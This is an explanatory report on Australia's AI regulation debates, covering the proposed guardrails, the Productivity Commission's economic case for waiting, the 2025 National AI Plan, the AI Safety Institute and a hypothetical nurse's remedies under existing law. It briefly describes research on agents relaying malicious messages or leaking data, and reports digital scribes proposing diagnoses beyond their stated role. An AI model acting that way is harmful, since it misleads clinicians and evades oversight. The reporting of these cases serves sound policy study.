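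CHOICE supported an AI Act mainly because it expected harmful products to appear in the gaps between sectors, especially when a new business does not clearly belong to any of them. It also wanted a digital ombudsman to send complaints to the right place, since a person harmed by an AI product may not know whether the problem falls under privacy, discrimination or consumer law. Such an office would be useful under all three options.

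Any AI Act risks going out of date. To deal with this, Angus and colleagues proposed that Parliament legislate the basic duties and leave the details to disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that the government can make without a new Act and that Parliament can overturn. The Australian Information Industry Association also suggested using delegated legislation to revise the list of high-risk uses, although it disagreed with Angus and colleagues about the law that this legislation would belong to.

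They were also closer on enforcement than the labels imply. The association wanted its narrow option 2 to come with an "effective regulatory body or mechanism", although the department's version of option 2 left enforcement to existing regulators. The difference was that the association's body would have to balance safety against innovation and take advice from industry.

Supporters of option 3 disagreed among themselves. CHOICE wanted an AI Commissioner with civil and criminal penalties and some power to make rules. The Australian Human Rights Commission also wanted an AI Commissioner, but put more weight on educating the public and helping existing regulators. Angus and colleagues suggested that a central body might not need to be permanent. They were also willing to exempt some heavily regulated sectors and to start with government agencies, where stricter rules could apply immediately.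 ACCAN, which represents communications consumers, wanted economy-wide rules as a default baseline.

The Human Rights Commission acknowledged that its preferred option was "neither a panacea nor a timely solution". It wanted Parliament to keep passing narrow laws on urgent harms, as it had recently done by criminalising sexual deepfakes, while working on the broader law. The commission had made 38 recommendations on AI and related technology in 2021, and the government had not implemented most of them.

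Some in industry also objected to technology-neutral law. In November 2025 the New South Wales government introduced a bill to amend the state's work safety law, which is roughly how option 1 would work. The bill covered any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The Minerals Council of Australia objected that this went far beyond AI and might include almost any automated mining equipment.

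### How closely to follow other countries

Australia imports most of the AI it uses, and the Productivity Commission concluded that it should usually be a "regulation-taker". Local rules that differed from other countries' rules would add costs for firms that use foreign models or sell to larger markets. An overseas company might also decide that Australia was too small to justify a separate compliance process, though the commission did not estimate how likely this was.

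The advice to avoid rules unique to Australia is sound, but it leaves open whose rules to follow, and the commission itself noted that approaches around the world were diverging. A business that sells hiring software in Europe would prefer Australia to copy the European Union, while one that sells only to Americans would not. The advice could therefore support a European-style AI Act about as well as it supports having no Act.

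The Australian Information Industry Association wanted Australia's conformity assessments to align with international standards and with those of the European Union and Canada, so that companies would not have to repeat them. But it did not want Australia to adopt the European law, which it considered too prescriptive. It also worried about Europe's new product liability rules, under which a court can presume that a product was defective if proving the defect would be excessively difficult. The Human Technology Institute took the opposite position on what Australia should do. The nurse's case shows why they disagreed, since a presumption would spare her from proving how the tool worked but leave the defendant to prove that it had worked properly.

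Supporters of stronger rules also drew on international comparisons. CHOICE and the Australian Human Rights Commission cited Europe's bans and its AI Act as models, and the Human Technology Institute suggested borrowing a definition of AI from a leading jurisdiction such as the European Union. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, Good Ancestors went further, urging Australia to be "courageous" and write domestic rules that would influence behaviour abroad. A country with a small share of the market can't easily force a large developer to change a model for everyone. It might have more success with a duty that is easy to meet, such as sharing existing test results.

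### What had changed by the 2026 inquiry

Parliament created the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 and closed submissions on 14 September. According to a petition on the campaigning site GetUp, addressed to the committee's only independent member, Kate Chaney, this left 16 working days to address 14 terms of reference. The petition also argued that Labor and the Coalition had very likely settled the findings already. That was a guess, but the timetable did favour organisations with paid staff to write submissions. Volunteers and small charities would have found it harder to contribute than in 2024, so the number of contributors on each side is again weak evidence of what Australians think.

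The unions' position had changed the most. In 2024 the ACTU was mainly concerned with AI at work. By July 2025 it wanted employers to reach enforceable "AI Implementation Agreements" with their staff on job security, retraining and privacy, backed by a National AI Authority and an AI Act, according to techpartner.news' *Unions want AI rules tightened*. In September 2026 the ACTU's new secretary called for a licensing regime, a stronger demand than guardrails because a company without a licence may not operate at all. Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, linked this call to warnings from inside the industry that people might lose control of the technology.

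The older concerns remained. Donnelly told the inquiry that workplace rules did not adequately protect people from job losses, surveillance or the use of their work to train AI without proper consent (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*). She asked for a regulator with enforcement powers over AI in workplaces. The Australian Services Union wanted a "worker-first" approach and more openness about coming changes (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*).

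Business groups had meanwhile shifted much of their opposition from the guardrails to changes in workplace law. When the House committee recommended changes to employment law in February 2025, Bran Black of the Business Council of Australia said the case for them had not been made and warned of "allowing unions to dictate decisions about workplace technology", InnovationAus reported. The Minerals Council of Australia remained concerned about new obligations even after the National AI Plan set the mandatory guardrails aside. It noted that the plan promised to make workers' rights "fit for purpose", and predicted that the government would amend the Fair Work Act during 2026.

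The largest developers also played a more prominent part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sent representatives to Australia for the inquiry, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Much of the 2024 debate concerned ordinary companies that build or buy high-risk software. By October 2026, the safety of frontier models was a central subject, along with the older dispute over copyright. OpenAI also gave evidence on how developers should report incidents.

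After Albanese announced the AI safety regulator on 10 November, the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* praised both the mandatory protections and the dedicated body to enforce them. But the announced regulator would oversee frontier AI developers, whereas Donnelly had asked the inquiry for a regulator of AI in workplaces. The overseas company that made the model behind the hiring tool might have to answer to the new regulator if its models were advanced enough, but the hospital network that uses the tool to choose its nurses would not.

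## The economic argument for waiting and the replies to it

In December 2024 Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission, which had recently argued against an AI Act, for five reports on raising productivity. In the interim version of one of them, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), released on 5 August 2025, the commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished checking existing law for gaps. The government had already set the guardrails aside by 10 December 2025, the date on the final version, so only the interim version could have influenced that decision.

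The commission's main concern was economic growth. Australia's productivity growth in the decade to 2020 had been the slowest of any decade in 60 years, and the commission thought AI could help reverse this. It worried that poorly designed rules would discourage businesses from using AI without making anyone safer.

### Gaps first, AI law last

The commission set out a more detailed version of the steps it had proposed in 2024:

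1. Each agency checks the laws it administers. It looks at how people use AI, whether that use adds to the risk of serious harm, and whether existing law already deals with the extra risk.
2. Where there is a gap, the government clarifies or amends the existing law, or helps the regulator enforce it better.
3. If that isn't enough, Parliament passes a new technology-neutral law.
4. Parliament considers rules specific to AI only as a last resort.

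This order makes sense if, as the commission believed, most of the harms AI causes are old ones that it has made easier to cause or more common. Its best example was sexual deepfakes. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. The law would still apply to fakes made with future technology.

The commission also used hiring as an example. It thought the law should target all employers who discriminate, not just those who do so by using AI recklessly. Australia already has such a law, but the nurse in the hospital case would benefit more from a duty to test the ranking tool beforehand. Parliament could make that duty technology-neutral by requiring employers to test all their hiring methods, including human recruiters, but this would cost far more than testing only the software.

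The Productivity Commission accepted in its final report that technology-neutral law sometimes fails. Imported cars, for instance, have to meet Australian design rules before anyone can drive them in Australia. Like car buyers, most buyers of hiring software can't tell by looking whether it is defective. The commission would still have wanted a review of employment and discrimination law before it accepted the comparison with cars.

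Its most convincing objection was that the guardrails would duplicate existing rules, a concern the department also had in 2024. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, had since found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its own rules. The objection is weaker for hiring software, which faces no comparable check, and the department's idea of giving precedence to equally strict sector laws would have avoided some of the duplication.

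The commission's approach is weakest on liability. It recognised that AI can make it harder to establish who is legally responsible for a harm, and that the guardrails might help in some cases. But it considered a single set of duties too rigid to cover every case, and left the details to the reviews.

Critics replied that the government had already looked for gaps. Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, pointed out that the guardrails followed two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, which had found existing laws inadequate. But that finding didn't identify the sections of each Act that had failed, the detail the commission wanted from the reviews. The Gradient Institute (2025) complained instead that the commission's recommendations on AI were not really about AI. It called for a national body to track what AI systems can do and the risks they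 pose. A review of existing law could easily miss risks that nobody has measured yet.

The Human Technology Institute suggested a compromise in which the government would review priority areas of law and develop the guardrails at the same time. The commission rejected this because officials would then design the guardrails without knowing which gaps they had to fill. That concern is reasonable, but the interim report would have kept the guardrails on hold until the government had completed and acted on all the reviews. It set no deadline, so one slow agency could have delayed a testing duty for hiring software indefinitely.

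### What changed by December

The commission dropped from its final report the separate recommendation to pause the guardrails, because the government was no longer pursuing them. It instead named the guardrails and the European Union's AI Act as examples of regulation that governments should use only as a last resort.

It also relaxed its test slightly. In August it would have considered AI-specific rules only where technology-neutral ones were "not feasible". By December it would also consider them where technology-neutral rules were feasible but could not adequately reduce the risk. The change matters for the hiring tool because a law against discrimination is feasible, and the dispute is about whether it protects people well enough.

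The commission had already objected that the guardrails ignored existing law and could classify ordinary chatbots as high-risk. It then objected that they regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm. That is true, since vendors would have decided for themselves what counted as a pass. But a rule about outcomes only works if somebody discovers the outcome, and the test results would often reveal it.

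The commission also changed how it described AI regulation internationally. In August it called AI-specific regulation relatively rare. In December, after reviewing all 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, it concluded that there was no consensus. It found that places with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the group's economic output, and places with no AI-specific law produced about 49%.

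More than 700 submissions had arrived in between. Business groups generally wanted to delay mandatory rules until the reviews were complete. Many others disagreed, including unions, child-safety organisations and the Governance Institute of Australia. A smaller group, including the Law Council of Australia, supported the reviews but had reservations about pausing the guardrails or other AI laws.

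### Where the A$116 billion comes from

The commission estimated that AI would add about A$116 billion to Australia's gross domestic product (GDP), and this figure dominated coverage of the interim report. The commission based it on existing forecasts for the United States, the European Union and Canada, not on a new study of Australian businesses. Those forecasts implied that AI would raise multifactor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, by between 0.5% and 13% over a decade.

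The commission then took the lowest of these forecasts, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and changed two of its assumptions.

| Step in the calculation | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where AI would be worth the cost | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Labour saved on an affected task | 21.5% | 21.5% |
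| Multifactor productivity gain on an affected task | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Total multifactor productivity gain over a decade | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The first change matters most because it triples the result. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, at 2022 prices. The commission expected computing to get cheaper and many firms to buy ready-made products. It assumed that half of AI use would involve custom systems, worth the cost for 50% of tasks, and half would involve ready-made ones, worth the cost for 90%, which gives an average of 70%. The 50% and 90% figures draw on research, also about computer vision, but the even split between custom and ready-made systems is an assumption.

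The second change raises the result by a little over 40%. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour, while the commission assumed that half of all uses would also save capital, because a firm that needs fewer programmers needs fewer laptops and less office space.

To estimate the effect on GDP, the commission divided the 2.3% productivity gain by 0.53, labour's share of Australian income. This allows for the extra investment that higher productivity tends to attract, and gives a rise of about 4.3% in both labour productivity and GDP.

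The commission's estimate of an extra A$116 billion "over the next decade" appears to be an annual figure, not a ten-year total. If A$116 billion is 4.3% of GDP, then GDP is about A$2.7 trillion, which is roughly what Australia produces in one year. So the estimate means that after a decade of adopting AI, the economy would be about A$116 billion a year larger than it would otherwise have been. If the gain built up evenly, the ten-year total would be nearer A$640 billion, so the commission's wording understated its own estimate.

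The estimate is also very uncertain, as the commission repeatedly acknowledged. The range runs from a 0.5% productivity gain, which would be worth about A$26 billion, to a 13% gain, which would be worth more than A$650 billion by the same method. The commission called its 2.3% figure conservative, and it may well be too low, because most of the evidence on time savings came from older, far less capable models and the calculation leaves out new products and faster scientific research. It could also be too high if firms adopt AI slowly or workers move into less productive jobs.

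Later figures provide little independent support. The consultancy EY (2026) also put the gain at up to A$116 billion, but it had aligned its assumptions with the commission's. EY's *The economic upside of AI for Australia* gives a narrow range for multifactor productivity, from 2.0% to 2.4% by 2036, because EY varied its assumption about AI's effect by only 10% in each direction. The technology industry's separate claim of A$115 billion a year is easy to confuse with the commission's number. The University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025) advised readers to treat the industry figure carefully because the companies behind it had a commercial interest in Australian regulation.

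### What the guardrails would have cost

The A$116 billion is the estimated difference between an economy that uses AI and one that doesn't, so it doesn't measure the effect of the guardrails. To measure that, the commission would have had to compare an economy that uses AI under the guardrails with one that uses it without them. It stated in an appendix that it had "not been able to directly estimate" the impact of AI reforms, and used the total as a benchmark instead.

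Under the commission's own formula, the annual gain after ten years would fall by about A$1.7 billion if the guardrails reduced the share of tasks where AI was worth using from 70% to 69%, and by about A$17 billion if they reduced it to 60%. The commission gave no evidence for either figure. Many of the tasks in the estimate, such as drafting emails, would not have been high-risk uses, so the guardrails would have affected them mainly through the duties on general-purpose models. A full comparison would also have to subtract the cost of the harms that the guardrails prevented from the lost gain.

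Neither version of the report estimates what a business would have spent on complying with the guardrails. The closest evidence concerns privacy law. The commission cited several studies of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organisations use personal information:

- Companies with at least 5,000 employees spent more than US$3 million on average to prepare for it.
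- European firms reduced their data storage by 26% relative to American ones.
- Investment in technology ventures fell by 24% relative to the United States.
- The number of new apps entering the global market halved.

These large effects show that a well-meant law can discourage innovation. But the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal information, whereas the guardrails would have covered high-risk AI and general-purpose models. The commission also warned that most of the evidence was short-term, so the effects may have faded as firms adapted.

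Even the cost of a long-established law is hard to measure. The commission estimated that complying with Australia's Privacy Act 1988 costs larger businesses on the order of A$2 billion a year. It started with a survey that implied A$9 billion, then divided that figure by five because the firms surveyed probably spent unusually heavily on privacy. It admitted that the choice of five was "somewhat arbitrary". An estimate for the guardrails would have been even rougher, because no business had ever been required to follow them.

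The commission also argued that the threat of regulation can delay investment before any law exists, and it had some direct testimony to support this. The Australian Information Industry Association told it that businesses had adopted a "wait-and-see" attitude. The software company MYOB wanted to know what was happening with the guardrails, and Montu, a company concerned about AI rules in health care, said that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". These complaints are mostly about indecision. Either passing or abandoning the guardrails would have ended it, but a pause with no deadline would have prolonged it.

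After the National AI Plan, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton similarly argued that moving unpredictably was a greater risk than moving slowly. The government then announced new mandatory rules within a year of dropping the guardrails, which probably made Australian policy look less predictable.

### Whether rules would make people readier to use AI

Supporters of regulation also argued on economic grounds, saying that people and businesses adopt AI more readily when they trust it. In June 2025 Ed Husic, who had recently lost his job as industry minister, called for an AI Act to build public confidence, according to InnovationAus' *Treasury ‘hard heads’ holding back tech sector*. The Human Technology Institute's *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025) argued that proportionate regulation supports productivity, and that the commission's forecast rested partly on unproven assumptions.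 The institute's summary, *HTI submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), added that regulation should ensure that the gains reach individuals.

The commission partly agreed. It wrote that consistent and reliable regulation can promote trust, which makes businesses more willing to invest. But it thought existing law, properly enforced, would do this better than a new Act.

Australians do seem to distrust AI. *Productivity Commission says government must pause plan for 'mandatory guardrails' on AI* (Jake Evans, 2025) reported that repeated surveys had found most Australians fear AI will do more harm than good. The final report cited a Stanford University index that placed Australia among the countries least optimistic about AI, along with the United States, Germany and Britain.

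Whether this distrust holds back adoption is less clear. In an Ipsos survey for Google of just over 21,000 adults in 21 countries, 49% of Australians said they had used AI in the past year, against an average of 48%. Americans are about as pessimistic as Australians, yet the United States attracts by far the most AI investment. CommBank's *AI, investment and regulatory reform key to lifting Australia’s flat productivity* (2026) reports that the commission's chair, Danielle Wood, described Australia as behind the United States, Britain and Canada on business adoption. If pessimism strongly discouraged adoption, the United States and Britain should be behind too.

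Distrust is also a poor explanation for why some Australian businesses use AI and others don't. In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted it, compared with 33% of those with fewer than five. Large and small firms sell to the same wary public, so the difference probably has more to do with money, time and skills. The commission suggested that Australia's low rate of business investment might partly explain why it lags behind other countries.

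This evidence doesn't rule out an effect. Australians might use AI more if they trusted it. Also, someone who tried a chatbot once counts as a user in the Ipsos survey. Deloitte surveyed 11,900 people in 13 countries and found that Australians used AI less than the Asia-Pacific average. A better test would follow similar businesses before and after a safety rule that applied to only some of them.

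The nurse may distrust ranking software, but the hospital network decides whether to buy it, and she can't easily refuse to have it rank her. The network's trust, however, could affect sales. If it can't tell a careful vendor from a careless one, it might buy from neither, or choose the cheaper product. A reliable certificate under guardrail 10 would give careful vendors an advantage. This is a better economic argument for the guardrails than general public confidence, though it depends on how thorough the assessments are.

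Trust can matter even if it has no effect on GDP. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* warned that people would not tolerate "being managed by a machine that doesn't explain itself", and that delay in setting clear rules could quickly erode trust. Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) argued that most Australians want the government to protect them from unfair AI systems. People can reasonably want that protection whether or not it makes them use AI more.

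### The August 2025 roundtable

The interim report came out two weeks before an economic roundtable at Parliament House from 19 to 21 August, and the sides had already taken their positions.

Business groups largely agreed with the commission. In late May, Bran Black of the Business Council of Australia had called for Australia to avoid broad, European-style laws, according to *Big Business Claims AI Will Boost Productivity*. He preferred existing regulation and wanted children to start learning about AI in primary school.

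In July the ACTU demanded an AI Act and enforceable agreements with staff (also reported in iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*), and it took these demands into the roundtable. In *AI regulation at the heart of the public sector roundtable pitch*, the public sector union, the CPSU, asked for early consultation, retraining and protection from AI surveillance. The media and arts union rejected the proposed pause on the guardrails (Pollock 2025, *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*).

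The unions and the commission were partly arguing about different things. The commission wanted to know whether gaps in the law let AI cause harm. The unions were also concerned about job losses, which can happen when an AI system works as intended and breaks no law. Testing and record-keeping would do little to prevent job losses, so passing the guardrails would not have satisfied the unions either.

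Husic publicly backed an AI Act again just before the interim report came out. In January, while still minister, he had said that the mandatory guardrails were in "the final stages" of development. By June he doubted that the government would pass an Act before the next election, and he blamed Treasury "hard heads" for holding back the technology sector. A year later he gave a different explanation for the retreat on regulation, telling ABC News (2026), "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump." Husic had lost his ministerial post and the policy, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but if he is right, the commission's economic case was not the only reason for the retreat.

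Chalmers took a position between the two sides. Before the roundtable, he wrote that the government would regulate "as much as necessary" to protect people but "as little as possible". Afterwards, he promised a review of gaps in existing law, the first step the commission had recommended, to decide whether Australia needed an AI Act. *There has been a roundtable on AI at parliament today* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the review was due by the end of the year. InnovationAus' *News Wrap* observed that the review seemed to continue the analysis officials had already spent two years on under Husic.

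The government may have been close to a decision before the review was finished. *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* cited four government sources, two of them ministers, who said Labor was moving away from new laws on AI's downsides. Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, was working on a lighter approach that relied mostly on existing regulation.

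## Relying on existing law after December 2025

The lighter approach that Tim Ayres had been preparing became policy on 2 December 2025, when the government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The plan aims to capture AI's economic opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. On safety, the government decided that each agency and regulator would handle AI harms in its own field under the laws it already administers, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute. Ministers would change particular laws that proved inadequate.

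*Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives several reasons for relying on existing law. Most of the relevant law is technology-neutral, so it already applies to AI. Regulators know their sectors and can target specific harms, such as AI-enabled abuse of women and girls. Building on familiar law also gives businesses certainty. If more regulation proved necessary, the government would "not hesitate to intervene". Much of this matches the Productivity Commission's advice to look for gaps in existing law first.

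The chapter never mentions the mandatory guardrails. In January 2024 the government found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm, and the chapter doesn't explain what had changed since. It describes strong protections against "many risks", which could be true even if the law had serious gaps elsewhere.

Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, saw attracting data centres as the plan's main goal and suggested that avoiding big legal changes made sense for that purpose. The plan advertises Australia's "stable operating environment" and notes that companies had announced data centre investments that could exceed A$100 billion. But the wish for investment is a better explanation for the reluctance to pass a broad AI Act than for the lack of rules for hiring tools, because a duty to test hiring software would make little difference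 to where anyone builds a data centre.

The government planned to monitor AI adoption, skills and responsible practices, using sources such as the National AI Centre's adoption tracker. These sources might show how many hospitals use ranking tools, but they wouldn't show how many nurses the tools unfairly reject. Without the number of unfair rejections, it is hard to know whether existing law is working.

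### The AI Safety Institute

The institute's budget was first reported as A$29.9 million. The Australian Government's reply to the Senate committee gives A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year. Both totals average about A$7.5 million a year over the first four years.

The institute studies "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train models, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody uses a system. It tests new models, helps regulators respond to what it finds, and works with other countries on safety research and standards.

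The assistant minister, Charlton, gave the fullest account of the institute's early work in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney in July 2026. He said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, started in May, according to Shepparton News, and some of her staff had worked at Google DeepMind or the British government's AI Security Institute. Also in May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise.

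One of the institute's first projects, with the Gradient Institute, studied what happens when many AI agents interact. An agent might pass a false or malicious message on to others, which could cause harm even though no single company had done anything wrong. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint statement by six ministers that July, described this project as finished. Another project, led by CSIRO, looks at how people can oversee and check very capable systems, and Charlton expected results later in 2026. According to Australia's AI Safety Institute, Australia has also joined other countries in testing how AI performs in different languages and whether agents leak data or assist fraud.

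The AI Safety Institute cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. It works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, so its access to their models probably depends on their cooperation. techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* reported that unions praised the institute's "capability to hold developers accountable" when the government announced it. But the institute can only give evidence to a regulator, which must then have a relevant law and be willing to enforce it.

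In the hospital case, the institute might find that the overseas company's general-purpose model tends to mark people down for career gaps, and warn the Australian Human Rights Commission. It would be much less likely to test one vendor's ranking software, and it has no role in deciding the nurse's complaint.

The budget is small by international standards. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, compared it with around A$460 million for the British institute in a 2025 spending review, A$11 million a year for Singapore's and A$50 million over five years for Canada's. Australia's institute therefore gets about two-thirds as much a year as Singapore's and three-quarters as much as Canada's. That may be enough to contribute to joint tests, but it is very little for testing frontier models and monitoring harms across the economy.

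### The nurse's options under existing law

The nurse has applied to the hospital network four times without getting an interview, and she doesn't know that software ranked her. If the network is privately run, several federal laws might help her, though different privacy and employment rules apply to many state hospitals.

| Law | What the nurse would need to show | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Sex Discrimination Act 1984 | The ranking disadvantages women | The nurse, through the Australian Human Rights Commission and then a court; the commission itself in some cases |
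| Fair Work Act 2009 | The network refused to hire her, allegedly because of her sex or caring responsibilities | The nurse, her union or the Fair Work Ombudsman |
| Privacy Act 1988 | The network mishandled her personal information or failed to make a required disclosure | The nurse, by complaint; the privacy regulator |
| Australian Consumer Law | The vendor made a misleading claim that caused her loss | Consumer regulators, the network or possibly the nurse |
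| Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 | Not applicable, because the tool isn't a medical device | Nobody, in this case |

#### Discrimination law

The Sex Discrimination Act fits the nurse's case best. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an employer applies the same practice to everyone but it disadvantages one sex. The nurse would not have to prove that anyone intended to disadvantage women. Once she showed the disadvantage, the network would have to prove that its practice was reasonable. It might argue that recent experience matters in nursing, which is true of some jobs, but it would have to explain why the tool penalised gaps so heavily.

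She would struggle to find out whether the tool is biased against women. Suppose a fair tool would shortlist 20% of similar applicants, and this one shortlists 20% of men but only 15% of women. If each application were independent, she would have a 41% chance of four rejections under the fair tool and a 52% chance under the biased one, so she can infer almost nothing from her own rejections. She would need the network's records for hundreds of applicants, and a court is unlikely to order their release on suspicion alone.

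If she did suspect the tool, she would complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle disputes but cannot order compensation. She could then go to a federal court. The vendor could also be liable if it had aided or permitted unlawful discrimination, though it would probably argue that it didn't know about the bias.

The commission can sometimes act without a complaint. The Act requires employers to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate sex discrimination at work, and since December 2023 the commission has been able to investigate whether they comply. Testing a ranking tool for bias could well be a reasonable measure. This duty is the closest thing in existing law to guardrail 4, and a point in favour of the government's approach. But it doesn't specifically mention testing software, and the commission would need some reason to investigate this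 employer out of thousands.

#### Workplace law

The Fair Work Act prohibits an employer from refusing to hire someone because of her sex or caring responsibilities. Unusually, if the nurse alleges a prohibited reason, the court presumes the allegation is correct unless the network proves otherwise.

However, the High Court ruled in 2012 that the test is the decision-maker's actual reason. The network's recruiters could truthfully testify that they had never opened her application and knew nothing about her caring responsibilities. A judge would then have to decide whose reason counts when software sorted the applications. It is also doubtful that this part of the Act covers indirect discrimination. Parliament could settle both points by amending the Act, which would be consistent with the government's approach.

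#### Privacy law and the disclosure duty

The nurse can already ask the network for the personal information it holds about her, which might include her ranking. The network could refuse if releasing the ranking would reveal how it evaluated her in a commercially sensitive decision. She might never think to ask for the ranking, because nobody has told her it exists.

A new duty starts on 10 December 2026. It is part of the Privacy Act's first principle, and OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), from the federal privacy regulator, began consultation on guidance for it. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, set out the test. An organisation must disclose its use of a computer program if:

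- the program uses personal information
- it makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

The ranking tool probably meets all three conditions. For the second, it doesn't matter whether the tool "determines" who gets the job, because choosing which applications recruiters read is at least directly related to the decision. The duty covers decisions made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the information earlier. It would cover a fifth application from the nurse in January 2027, but not the first four.

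*Transparency in automated decision-making*, from the firm Hamilton Locke, lists what the network must publish: the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to. One line saying that software uses applicants' employment history to help shortlist them might be enough. The network could put that line in its privacy policy, where few applicants would see it. It would not have to notify the nurse directly, as guardrail 6 would have required, or explain her ranking or reveal any test results.

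Even so, the line could be useful. A union or journalist could read the policies of every large hospital network to see which use software to rank applicants, and the Human Rights Commission could use the resulting list to decide whom to investigate. How useful the line is will depend partly on how much detail the regulator expects. MinterEllison reported that the regulator intended to publish its guidance by September 2026, after consultation closed on 15 June.

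#### Consumer and medical-device law

Consumer law would mainly protect the hospital network. Goods and services that cost a business less than A$100,000 generally come with consumer guarantees, according to Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025). If the network paid A$80,000 for a ranking tool that was unfit for its purpose, it could seek a remedy from the vendor. If it paid A$150,000, it would probably have to rely on its contract. The nurse would get nothing in either case because she didn't buy the tool.

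If the vendor had advertised the tool as free of bias, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) could sue it for misleading conduct without waiting for a victim. In a 2022 precedent, the ACCC won penalties against the travel site Trivago over an algorithm whose results misled customers. The nurse could sue too in principle, but she would have to link the advertisement to her own loss.

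Medical-device law applies only to products with a medical purpose, so a hospital network could own one AI tool that a regulator approved before sale and another that no one outside the vendor has tested.

### What the official reviews found

The government had funded reviews of several areas of law through a A$39.9 million package in its 2024–25 budget. Two of the reviews, published a few months before the plan, were broadly favourable to existing law.

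#### Consumer law

The main one of Treasury's six findings in October 2025 was that consumer law is "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI products, because its broad principles apply whatever technology a business uses. A company whose chatbot invents a refund policy, for example, can be liable even if it acted honestly and carefully. Treasury also found that Australians had protections similar to, and sometimes better than, those in the European Union, Britain and Singapore.

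The problems the review found were mostly about definitions. The law treats goods and services differently, and it isn't always clear whether software is a good or a service. The definition of "manufacturer" may also need amending for AI supply chains, and some of the defences may need amending because a manufacturer can keep changing a product after selling it. The government called these "minor changes" in Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), and promised to consult the states about them.

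Treasury was less convincing on the burden of proof. It accepted that consumers may struggle to prove that an AI system misled them by leaving something out, but concluded that the burden "remains appropriate". That judgement about fairness doesn't answer the practical objection that a person may be unable to see how the system works. Some participants in the review also worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm. Courts have not yet applied the law on safety defects to psychological harm, so it is unclear whether it would cover such a case.

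The review also considered a way to make parts of the voluntary standard compulsory without an AI Act. The minister for consumer affairs can already set mandatory safety standards for consumer goods, including the tests they must pass, and one submission suggested using this power to enforce the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Treasury saw no evidence yet to justify this, and most participants opposed it. The power covers only household goods and a few related services, so it wouldn't apply to the hiring tool. The vast majority of participants also thought discrimination and privacy should be left to laws other than consumer law.

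#### Therapeutic goods

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, called its framework "largely appropriate" in *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made 14 findings after a consultation that drew 53 formal responses. Several findings concern legal terms written for physical products. For instance, it isn't clear who counts as the "sponsor" of software that an overseas company offers through an Australian website. Some offences depend on what a "person" does, which makes them awkward to apply when an AI system acts without its deployer's knowledge.

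The review's most worrying evidence is about digital scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. Doctors told the regulator that scribes often propose diagnoses or treatments the doctor hadn't mentioned, although developers say their scribes only summarise and so are not medical devices. Scribes that make such proposals probably are medical devices, and developers may be supplying them illegally without approval. The regulator also heard that some users had stopped checking AI outputs carefully after a short trial.

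Australia's existing law is strongest in this field, which has a specialist regulator and checks before sale, yet unapproved products still reached clinics. The scribes are therefore evidence that passing a law, whether an old one or an AI Act, is not enough. A company that can argue its product falls outside the definition may be able to sell it for a long time before anyone checks.

#### Automated decisions in government

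The case for new rules on government decisions comes from Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It averaged people's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits.

Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and went on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden A$13,000 of it. The government would then raise a debt and leave her to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

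Robodebt used simple division rather than machine learning. It was unlawful under the social security law of the time, yet it ran for more than four years before the government conceded a test case. Supporters of existing law can point out that no new AI statute was needed to make the scheme illegal. But each victim had to discover the error and fight it individually, as the nurse would have to.

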